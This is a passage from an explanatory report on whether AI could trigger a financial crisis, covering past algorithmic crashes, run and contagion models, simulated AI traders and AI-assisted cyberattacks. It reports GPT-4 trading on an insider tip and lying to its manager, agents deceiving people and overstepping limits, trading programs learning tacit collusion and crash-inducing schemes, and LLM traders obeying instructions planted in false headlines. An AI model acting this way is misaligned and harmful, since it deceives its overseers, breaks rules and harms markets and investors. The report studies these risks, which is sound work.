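The timing of the order supports this view. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official finding that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45. It sold the other 40,000, more than half the order, after the worst of the crash and mostly while prices were recovering.

An honest investor who sells a few billion dollars of assets through a badly designed program can therefore help push the whole American market down by 5%, at least on a day when buyers are already leaving. The damage did not last, and one likely reason is that prices recovered before most lenders could demand more money from borrowers, so the slower loop of forced selling never started.

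### Knight Capital, 2012

One mistake in installing software nearly ruined Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the regulator's order against the firm, describes how a technician updated seven of eight servers and missed the last, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the old program started running again and repeatedly filled 212 customer orders, because it no longer detected when an order was complete.

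In 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account holding the positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

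Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, including moves of more than 10% in 37 of them. The market as a whole did not crash, even though the unwanted positions were larger than the sell order of May 2010. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so its net position was only about $350 million. The error shows that a faulty program can trade billions of dollars of shares before anyone stops it, and that a program without a plan may do far more harm to its owner than to the market.

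### What AI might add

The programs in these three cases followed fixed rules and could not learn. Laboratory experiments offer some evidence about how AI traders behave, but most of the argument that AI would make crashes worse comes from mathematical models.

Danielsson and Uthemann model a financial system in which each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. The system survives if few enough investors run. Staying costs an investor an amount c and earns a larger amount, b, if the system survives. Running costs nothing and earns nothing. An investor therefore does better by staying if enough others stay, and by running otherwise.

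In the model, an investor at the tipping point between staying and running treats every proportion of other investors running, from none to all, as equally likely. If the system can survive a proportion θ of investors running, its chance of survival is therefore θ. Staying has a cost c and brings a benefit b if the system survives, so it is worth bθ − c on average. This is zero when θ equals c/b, and the system collapses if θ is lower. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, the system collapses if it cannot survive a quarter of its investors running.

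Danielsson and Uthemann then suppose that AI investors always get out in time, while humans who try to run succeed only with probability p. If AI makes up a proportion μ of investors, the threshold becomes:

(c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose p is 0.6. The threshold is then 15% if all investors are human, 20% if half are AI and 25% if all are AI. A system that can survive 18% of its investors running would be safe with only human investors but would collapse if half were AI. The result depends on how easily investors can leave, so a phone app that let people withdraw their savings instantly would have a similar effect.

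AI also changes the information that investors act on. If it gives each investor a more accurate picture of the system's health, the threshold stays the same, but fewer investors run from a sound system and almost all run from a weak one. If AI investors rely heavily on the same data, the same conditions can lead to either calm or a run, depending on what investors expect one another to do.

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably make ordinary days calmer but crises faster and more severe, with events that once took days or weeks unfolding in minutes or hours. Their formulas support the claim about severity better than the claim about speed, because everyone in the model decides at the same time. The separate argument for faster crises is that the first investors to sell get the best price, so each tries to sell before the others, and AI can do this much faster than people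 can. This is plausible, but Danielsson and Uthemann did not fit their model to data from real AI investors.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study how trouble spreads from one AI agent to another. Both work for the Federal Reserve, but their preliminary monograph gives only their own views. They use a self-exciting process, a type of model also used for earthquakes and aftershocks. In their model, agents take harmful actions at some base rate, and each harmful action temporarily raises the chance of more.

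The important quantity is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. At a ratio of 0.5, one event triggers half an event on average, which triggers a quarter, and so on, for a total of two events counting the first. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − ratio), so a ratio of 0.9 gives 10 events. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the process is stable only if the ratio is below 1. The loop of forced selling has much the same structure, with a ratio of 0.4 in the example above.

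Splitting the agents into isolated groups lowers the ratio. If all agents affect one another equally and the ratio is 2, dividing them into four equal groups reduces it to 0.5. This would be hard in a financial market, where everyone can see the same prices and react to them.

Nagaraj and Lee also show how agents can fail together without a chain reaction. A fault in a shared AI model affects every agent that uses it, and adding more agents does not reduce the risk. Using different models would help, but not if the agents copy one another more when conditions are bad, a form of herding. In a simulation of agents with no shared model, this copying alone raised average harm in the worst 5% of cases to 0.29 on an arbitrary scale, compared with 0.17 across all cases.

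The numbers in the monograph are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call estimating real ones the central open problem. They also warn that total losses alone cannot show whether agents triggered one another, copied one another or reacted to the same shock. So their theory explains why a tipping point could exist, but nobody can yet use it to tell how close a real market is to one.

Another open question is how similar AI traders have to be before they become dangerous. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, distinguish between the features a trading program extracts from raw data and the forecast it makes by weighing those features. Two programs with the same features can make different forecasts on ordinary days because they weigh them differently. But if the features leave out an important warning sign, both programs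 will miss it, and they may make the same mistake at the same time.

Qiu and Han expect markets to become fragile before AI traders are identical. Similar traders would produce smoother price trends, which would make risk look low and encourage larger positions. Once the traders' features passed a tipping point in similarity, a shock would make them sell together. Qiu and Han prove that more similar features put a tighter limit on how far two forecasts can differ, but this does not establish that a tipping point exists. The policy section of their draft calls the tipping point a finding, but the draft reports no simulation results, so the tipping point is still a hypothesis.

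They propose a good test of whether similar features make crashes more likely. Researchers would build two groups of traders whose forecasts varied equally in calm conditions, but only one group would have similar features. Both groups would then face the same shocks. If the group with similar features crashed more often, regulators who compared only the traders' forecasts in calm periods would miss the danger.

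### What a single trader would need

An AI that tried to start a crash by itself would need capital. A trader who sells futures must deposit cash as security. If the deposit were 5% of the position's value, a position the size of the 2010 order would require about $205 million, and every 1% rise in prices would cost the trader another $41 million. The firm that placed the 2010 order could afford it because it had a $75 billion portfolio, whose gains would offset losses on the futures.

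The AI would also need a broker to give it credit and pass on its orders. American brokers must set credit and capital limits for their customers in advance and block orders that exceed them. The SEC penalised Knight for breaking the same rule, which also covers a broker's own trading. Under these limits, an AI with an ordinary retail account should be stopped long before it could sell billions of dollars of futures. It could move the price of a rarely traded stock with much less money, but a fall in one small stock is unlikely to force many leveraged funds to sell.

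To cause a crash, an AI would above all need a market that was already fragile. If each dollar of sales leads to another 40 cents of sales, an initial sale of $1 billion leads to total sales of about $1.7 billion. If each dollar leads to another 90 cents, the total is $10 billion. The money an AI would need therefore depends heavily on other investors' debts and on how quickly buyers would withdraw, neither of which a trader can see clearly in advance. If the AI misjudged them, other investors would buy at the lower prices and leave it with a loss. If its sales did cause a crash, the market would have been so close to one that ordinary bad news might have caused it anyway.

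## What have AI traders done in experiments?

Researchers have put two kinds of AI into simulated markets. Reinforcement learning programs start with no information about trading and learn from the profits and losses on their own orders. LLMs receive a description of the market and respond with an order. An LLM's training data probably describes tricks such as price manipulation, which a reinforcement learning program can find only by trial and error.

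### Do AI traders manipulate markets or break rules unprompted?

Programs that learn can stop competing with one another even though nobody tells them to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with two AI speculators that know what an asset is worth. The other participants are noise traders, who buy and sell at random; long-term investors, who buy more when the price falls but ignore news; and a market maker, who sets the price.

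The speculators earn the most together if they hold back. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4 shares, the price rises by $8, and each makes $16. If each buys only 3 shares, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18. But a speculator who cheated by buying 4.5 shares while the other stuck to 3 would make $20.25 and leave the other with $13.50. Regulators have usually assumed that human traders need some explicit agreement to avoid cheating like this.

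Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table estimating the profit from each possible order in each situation. It usually places the order with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the table with the result. The programs were given the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, but could not communicate. In a market with little random trading, they ended up about three-quarters of the way from full competition to a perfect cartel, and earned about 10% more than they would have under competition. In the example above, this would be about $17.50 each.

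To find out why the programs kept to this arrangement, the economists forced one of them to trade more aggressively for a single round. That program made extra money at the other's expense. In the next round both programs traded aggressively, which cost them both money, and after about one more round they returned to trading less aggressively. When the economists hid the previous price, so that neither program could detect cheating, the extra profits from the arrangement disappeared. The programs had learned to retaliate, which made cheating unprofitable.

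In a market with a lot of random trading, the programs also earned more than they would have by competing, but for a different reason. An aggressive order sometimes lost a lot of money by bad luck. The program then estimated that such orders would do badly and stopped placing them, so it never corrected the estimate, even though they were usually profitable. Both programs became too cautious, which raised profits for both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". When the economists made one program trade aggressively, the other did not react.

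Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", which he counted 322 times in the Wharton paper, including variants. He asked how traders could have a secret agreement without any agreement. His objection works well for the market with a lot of random trading, where the programs ignored each other, but less well for the quieter market, where each program punished the other for cheating.

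High profits alone would be poor evidence of collusion, at least among LLMs. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated a classic 1962 experiment in which buyers and sellers call out prices until they agree. Human traders in such markets reliably find nearly all the trades that benefit both sides. Markets of LLMs from two companies did not, and their prices could stay above the competitive level even without collusion. The smallest model came closest to the human result.

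This kind of collusion would not crash a market by itself, but it makes the market less liquid and leaves prices further from what assets are worth, so a later wave of selling could do more damage. Collusion may also emerge less easily outside a simulation. Both simulated speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, and collusion gets harder as more speculators join. The programs also needed between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round a second, day and night, this would take between eight months and 1,600 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, or trade much faster, but a real market would keep changing while the program learned.

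A follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), is more relevant to crashes. Its speculators can plan ahead, which the earlier programs could not. They trade alongside trend followers, who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen, and arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices but have limited means. Goldstein (2026) explained the results to central bankers in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. After some good news, the planning programs all buy more than the news justifies. The rising price attracts trend followers, and the programs sell to them before the price falls back. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) called this fall a "crash-like reversal". The programs can also sell until the trend followers panic, then buy back at low prices.

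Dou points out that such a scheme is harder to keep up than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far from its proper level, each speculator is tempted to get out before the others. If the price never gets that far, the others can do little to punish a speculator who did not take part. Without communicating, the programs overcame both problems by learning a more complicated version of the earlier retaliation. Where trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that made the market much more fragile.

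Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the Bank of England's fear that AI might learn to profit from market stress. The programs created turbulence without being told to, because it was profitable. But they needed many trend followers to exploit, and they made their money when the price returned to the asset's true value, so a scheme like this would produce something closer to a flash crash than to a lasting collapse.

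The best-known case of an LLM trader breaking the rules is a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio for a struggling firm and received a tip about an unannounced merger. It had been warned against insider trading, and nobody had told it to use the tip or to lie, but it often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a false reason for the trade.

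This experiment shows that an LLM can behave like this under pressure, but GPT-4 is several generations old, so it doesn't show how often a current model would. METR found this year that AI agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, which suggests that newer models still have the tendency. GPT-4's illegal trade would also hardly disturb a market, because an insider who buys before a merger is announced moves the price towards the level it will soon reach.

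### Do they act alike?

AI traders could do damage without coordinating if they all made the same mistake. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable LLMs trade more alike. The researchers gave seven models the same 64 market descriptions, which differed in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They ran each model five times on every description and averaged its answers.

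Sensible traders should all buy when the price is below the true value, so it is harmless for models to agree on that. Ross and colleagues therefore removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained and compared what was left. The more capable the two models in a pair were on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the more similar their remaining behaviour was. Capability and whether the same company had made both models together accounted for roughly half of the variation in similarity between pairs. Coming from the same company made no clear difference, so a regulator could not solve the problem just by making firms buy their AI from different suppliers.

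The similarity matters because independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group, while shared mistakes do not. If each of N traders has mistakes with variance σ² (a measure of their size), and the average correlation between two traders is ρ, the variance of the group's average mistake is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the group grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Ten traders would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent. However many such traders there were, their average would be no steadier than that of two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a more extreme result, in which ten LLM forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

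The evidence for the finding about capability is weaker than the 21 pairs suggest, because they came from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect much of the result. "Mistake" may also be the wrong word for what Ross and colleagues measured. They acknowledge that the remaining behaviour can include well-reasoned responses to trends or to the traders' own holdings. Two good analysts who read the same report will agree more than two careless ones, but their agreement does not mean that both are wrong.

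The researchers then simulated a market to see how similar behaviour would affect prices. LLM traders, noise traders and a market maker took part for 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to 90 after another third. The traders saw a fairly accurate estimate of this value. The price followed the true value more closely when LLMs replaced more of the noise traders. When all the traders were LLMs, the price differed from the true value by an average of about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking depended mostly on how strongly each model traded when it saw a wrong price.

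The benefit disappeared when all the traders read the same false commentary. In every round, eight messages said that the estimate was 25–30% too high. The more LLMs in the market, the further the price was from the true value. With only LLMs trading, the error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. When the LLMs had instead read vague, mixed commentary, every order they placed pushed the price in the right direction. With the false messages, this was true of 68% of orders from Gemini, 54% from Haiku and 42% from Sonnet, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

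Both results need qualifying. Even with harmless commentary, prices became more volatile as the share of LLMs rose, so the market was more accurate but not calmer in every way. The false messages also included an instruction to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether LLMs obey text they read. A human trader who trusted the same messages would have sold too.

The two halves of the study are also less connected than its title suggests. The first compares models of different capability, while the second varies the number of LLMs in the market, using one model at a time. Ross and colleagues have shown that more capable models behave more alike and that LLMs sharing false information misprice an asset together, but they have not shown that replacing weaker models with stronger ones makes a market less stable.

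The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market in which LLMs manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare the LLMs with managers that follow fixed rules. It will also examine how LLMs interpret information and divide their money among investments, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. In its June update, BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

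### Do they herd or form bubbles?

The evidence on herding is mostly reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used AI traders to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals and published in 2009. Each trader receives a private clue about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little, but can also see how others have traded and may herd by copying them instead of using the clue.

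Hansen and Lee, of the Federal Reserve, gave the professionals' instructions to four LLMs, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon. Depending on the version of the experiment, the LLMs followed their own clue in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They ignored it to trade on other people's behaviour in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the LLMs did this, they usually traded against the crowd. If investors took more advice from such models, markets might have fewer of the bubbles that form when people buy because others are buying.

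Following other traders can be sensible because their trades can reveal what they know. If ten traders before you have bought, their combined clues may be better than yours. The LLMs relied too much on their own clues and sometimes made less profit as a result. Hansen and Lee then ran a version in which they explained to the LLMs how to make the most profitable decision. These LLMs did follow others when it was profitable, though still not readily. A bank or fund would probably give its AI similar guidance, so the results from the unguided LLMs may be a poor indication of how professional investors' AIs would trade.

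The LLMs were not perfectly logical either. The original experiment used neutral colours for the clues. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the results hardly changed. When they swapped the colours, the models made very few rational decisions, although the swap would not matter to a simple trading program.

These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, because traders can end up doing the same thing without herding. In the Federal Reserve experiment, each LLM had its own clue, so following it kept the LLMs from all making the same trade. If thousands of LLMs read the same headline, they can all sell at once without copying one another. Hansen and Lee say they did not study the danger of many firms using the same model.

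A second study, *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), tested whether LLMs would create a bubble, in which prices rise far above what an asset is worth. It used an experiment well known for producing bubbles among people. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash, and trades for 30 rounds. A share pays either 0.4 or 1 each round, for an average of 0.7, and the experimenter buys it back for 14 at the end. Cash earns 5% interest each round, so 14 units of cash also earn 0.7. A share is therefore worth 14 throughout, and anyone who pays much more is betting that someone else will pay even more.

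Henning and colleagues filled each market with 20 copies of one LLM and compared the results with 19 markets of human traders. The table gives the typical distance between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

| Traders | Typical error | What prices did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell below 14, then recovered |
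| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Rose in a small bubble, then fell below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Rose in a bubble, then crashed |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Kept rising, with no crash |
| People (average of all markets) | 20.7 | Rose in a large bubble |

Every model, including those that produced bubbles, did far better than people. The researchers also ran three markets in which all six models traded with one another. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third had a clear bubble, though smaller than the bubbles human traders produced. So traders that are mostly sensible on their own can produce a bubble together.

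This is good evidence that LLMs can avoid a mistake that people make repeatedly, but the test was easy in that the instructions contained everything needed to work out that a share was worth 14. Nobody can do this for a share in a real company, because its future profits can only be estimated. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and they may well have read about such a famous experiment during training.

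Other simulations have been less reassuring. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that LLM traders share some human biases, including a tendency to expect recent price changes to continue. The planning programs exploited this same tendency. Changing the traders' instructions also altered how the whole market behaved, so the effect of these traders depends heavily on what the people who deploy them tell them to do.

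Runs are a separate problem from bubbles. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) described an experiment in which AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money early. The researchers vary whether the investors know the true state of the economy and whether the payoffs are risky, and count how many withdraw even though conditions are good. The experiment is relevant to Danielsson and Uthemann's models of runs, which assume that AI investors withdraw faster than people but do not test whether they would choose to withdraw.

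### Can compromised agents spread damage?

Most of these experiments use AI traders that nobody has attacked. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examines what happens when someone deceives the traders or takes them over. The researchers first tested three LLMs released in 2026 by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. Each held a position in a stock and sold all of it after reading a false headline. The models also sold everything in response to real hoaxes, including a fake press release that reduced the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

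The researchers then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents copied the LLMs' decisions. With 400 agents, one false headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived almost together, leaving no time for buyers to appear. The attacker only needed all the agents to read and believe the same headline, and did not have to take over any of them.

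Agents could also worsen a crash that something else had started, without any attack. The simulation reproduced a 9.2% fall like the one in May 2010, and adding 400 agents that sold as prices fell deepened it to 17.3%. This is the clearest experimental sign that LLM traders could amplify a crash.

The same simulations suggest that fairly simple controls would prevent both effects. One control automatically froze an agent's orders without waiting for the LLM to respond, and the other was a hard limit on losses that the LLM could not override. Together they removed the crashes in all 15 variations of the simulation tested. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks did not help, because it did not begin in any of 300 runs with a false headline.

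Few designers seem to have built such controls into their agents. The researchers reviewed 15 academic designs for LLM traders, seven of which came with published code. None of the seven used anything outside the LLM to enforce a limit on losses or position size. This is weaker evidence about commercial products, because academic code often leaves out the part that places real orders, and brokers have limits of their own. The ratings also involved some judgement. The researchers' conclusions from the papers matched what they found in the code in 39 of 63 cases.

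Damage could also pass from one agent to another. The study calculates that if ten agents read the same channel, one compromised agent could start an outbreak, even if they used the model that best resists such attacks. If each of the ten readers has more than a one in ten chance of falling for a harmful message, each compromised agent will compromise more than one other on average (a branching ratio above 1). The estimate comes from published attack success rates, and the researchers did not observe an outbreak among real trading agents.

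It is hard to tell how many real agents the 400 in the simulation represent. Their effect depends on how much of the trading in a stock they account for. The orders of 400 ordinary retail customers would be a negligible share of the trading in a company like Apple, but they could far exceed what the few buyers of a tiny company's shares are willing to take. Real agents also differ in their models and instructions, and they check the news at different times. If their sales were spread over an hour instead of a few seconds, other investors could find out that the headline was false and buy.

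### What simulated markets cannot show

Goldstein argues that laboratory results carry over to real markets more easily for AI than for people. People may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, but an algorithm cannot detect that it is in one. This argument is fair for Q-learning programs, which receive only a few numbers as input, but less convincing for LLMs, which can often infer from their instructions that the market is not real. Real markets may also behave differently from experimental ones, even if the AI trader behaves the same way in both.

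In a real market, traders who have borrowed money can be forced to sell. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with a single asset, where traders could run out of cash or shares but had no lenders to force them to sell. A simulated trader's bankruptcy also costs no one else money. The experiment can therefore show that LLMs would push a price the wrong way, but not whether the fall would then ruin a bank.

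The experiments provide little evidence about how people would respond. Noise traders stand in for other investors, and they buy and sell at random even when a price is absurdly low. Real investors might buy, as some companies did in 1987, or they might panic and sell even faster than the AI. Hansen and Lee, and Henning and colleagues, compared AI traders with people but did not let them trade with each other. Goldstein and his colleagues have begun to study markets where people and AI trade together. They expect people to keep some advantage from information that algorithms don't have, while AI is better at learning from prices.

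Simulated markets also have no regulator who might fine a firm or make it switch off its program. The programs that learned to collude risked only a round or two of retaliation. A real firm that noticed suspiciously high profits would have to consider the risk of an investigation, although Goldstein warns that regulators usually look for evidence of communication or intent, and algorithms may leave no evidence of either. The threat of a fine can influence an AI trader only if its owner trains or supervises it with that threat in mind.

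The experiments also didn't give any AI a reason to hurt people. The planning programs made prices crash because it was profitable, and the LLMs that sold on false news were trying to avoid losses. The results are therefore evidence about crashes caused for profit or by accident, not evidence that an AI would want a crash for its own sake. Researchers could tell an AI to do as much damage as possible to a simulated market, but this would measure only what it could do if asked.

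## Could an AI cause a financial crisis through cyberattacks or false news?

An AI with no money to trade could still try to cause a financial crisis. It could disable the computers that banks rely on, or spread a false story that makes people sell shares or withdraw their savings.

### How one bank's failure to pay spreads

Banks send one another money all day, for their customers and for themselves. In the United States, the largest payments go through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs to move money between the accounts banks hold with it. The balances in these accounts are called reserves. On an average day in 2018, banks sent about $2.8 trillion through Fedwire but held only about $2 trillion of reserves in total. They could send more than they held because each bank used the payments it received to make its own.

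Suppose a bank starts the day with $20 billion of reserves. It expects to send $50 billion and receive $50 billion, including $15 billion from one very large bank. If a cyberattack stops the large bank from paying, the smaller one ends the day with $5 billion. The large bank keeps receiving money, because Fedwire completes a payment when the sender requests it, even if the recipient's computers are down. The missing $15 billion stays in the large bank's account because the bank can't send it.

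In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) estimated how far this problem would spread. They took actual Fedwire payments from 2018, removed everything that one of the five most active banks had sent on a given day, and recalculated the reserves every other bank would have had left. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. If the smaller bank in the example had average reserves of $20 billion and a standard deviation of $2 billion, it would count as impaired below $16 billion.

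In the 2021 revision of the study, an attack on one of the five most active banks impaired only about 6% of banks on average, but these were often very large and held 38% of the assets of all the banks that had not been attacked. The top five make almost half of all payments, so much of the damage came from one giant bank failing to pay another. The final version, which Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) published in the Journal of Financial Economics, put the average share of assets at 31%. In the 2021 version, an attack on a technology supplier shared by several large and medium-sized banks was worse, impairing banks with 60% of all assets, including the supplier's own customers.

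An impaired bank has not necessarily failed. The bank with $5 billion left can still make some payments and borrow more from the Federal Reserve. American banks also hold far more reserves, relative to the payments they make, than they did before 2008.

The economists also considered what would happen if banks tried to protect themselves by stopping payments for the rest of the day once their outgoing payments exceeded their incoming ones by more than they ever had that year. This hardly increased the number of impaired banks, but many more payments went unmade. Including those of the attacked bank, the missing payments came to roughly 7% of a normal day's Fedwire total. That is more than 2.5 times daily U.S. GDP, but the comparison with GDP makes the disruption sound larger than it is, because banks move far more money each day than the economy produces. Most of the payments that other banks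 held back were transfers to banks, not payments for customers.

A longer attack would be much more serious. The economists calculated that bringing every impaired bank back up to its threshold would take $122 billion on the first day and $1 trillion on the fifth, or about a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time. By then 37% of banks would have had negative balances. This calculation assumes that nobody intervenes and that the other banks keep paying as usual for five days, so it is a better guide to the size of the rescue needed than to the likely damage.

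Central banks know how to deal with a shortage of cash. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged the buildings and communications of several banks in Manhattan, payments became badly uncoordinated. The Federal Reserve supplied a great deal of cash, and the system recovered. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) provides further evidence that cash helps. It estimates that a cyberattack in late February or early March 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting markets, would have had about 50% more impact than one during the rest of that year. The estimated impact began to fall in the second week of March, just as the Federal Reserve was adding large amounts of cash to the system.

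Cash is less useful if an attacker has altered a bank's records, because nobody can be sure which payments the bank has made or how much each customer owns. Staff might need to rebuild the records before the bank could reopen, and customers of other banks might withdraw money, not knowing whether their own bank was affected. If the missing payments in the 2018 data had become permanent losses, one in 20 of the impaired banks would have lost at least 37% of its core capital. However, depositors cannot start a run on a bank whose payment systems are down.

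Eisenbach and colleagues report that no cyberattack had caused a crisis across the American financial system by January 2025. A 2023 attack on ION Markets, a technology supplier, prevented some of its customers from booking and processing derivatives trades, but the disruption stayed limited. The researchers also cite a study of a real attack on another American supplier, in which the disruption spread from bank to bank much as their model predicts.

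There may have been no such crisis partly because most attackers want money. The pre-mortem cites a count of malicious data breaches in 2020. Among those with a known source, criminals seeking money caused 67%, and states and political activists caused the rest in equal shares. Like traders who bet on a crash, thieves and ransom gangs need the financial system to keep working well enough for them to get paid.

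### What changed in 2026

The pre-mortem assumes a successful attack and does not estimate how likely one is. The likelihood depends partly on how many people have the skill to carry out an attack, and AI now supplies much of that skill.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete such tasks before April 2025.

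Real attacks require many steps in a row, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

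The institute has had to keep revising its forecasts. In November 2025, the institute thought AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. By February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend implied.

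These results do not show that an AI could take over a large bank. The institute gave Mythos Preview access to the network at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is evidence that AI agents can get into a real company's systems, but large banks spend heavily on security and regulators inspect them. Smaller banks and suppliers may be easier targets.

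Some critics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in software from working out how to exploit it. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

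The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, including several that had used the model to check their own software, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more simply because they searched harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that had been heavily audited and checked with earlier AI tools. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that if such models became widely available, companies would have to repair their software much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

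Financial officials reached a similar view over the summer. In her June speech, Breeden called cyber risk her "most proximate" concern for financial stability, ahead of the trading agents she also discussed. The Financial Stability Board (2026) coordinates financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 31 August it published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies. Bailey also called cyber risk the most immediate concern about advanced AI. He asked governments to support the safe release of new models, and asked financial firms to ensure that they and their main technology suppliers could recover from an attack.

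According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, Bailey wrote that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to damage confidence in the whole market, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers. His letter also discussed rising leverage and high share prices. He warned that one large shock, or several together, could expose many weaknesses at once, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). This is consistent with the New York economists' finding that an attack would do more damage in a market already under stress.

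Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and Breeden is one of his deputies, so their warnings are not independent. Neither said that an AI-assisted attack was likely to cause a crisis. They were ranking dangers within finance, and their ranking suggests that people who fear a financial crisis caused by AI should worry more about hacking than about trading.

### Will AI help attackers or defenders more?

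A bank can use the same models to find its own flaws before an attacker does. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, says that advanced AI reduces the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack, but also helps defenders find flaws, detect threats and respond faster. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, tested Mythos Preview and other advanced models and told customers that the models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

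Defenders also get a head start if AI companies give them new models first, as Anthropic did. Breeden said models anyone can download might be only four to eight months behind the best private ones. A bank therefore has a few months to use a new model before attackers have something comparable, assuming nobody steals or misuses the private model first.

After someone finds a flaw, the software company still has to write a repair, and every bank and supplier that uses the software has to install it. Attackers can study a published repair to learn about the flaw, so firms that install it late may be in more danger than before. Repairs can also cause failures. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. If AI finds thousands of flaws and firms rush to repair them, similar accidents could become more common. Breeden wants authorities to consider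 it more likely that several firms will be disrupted at once.

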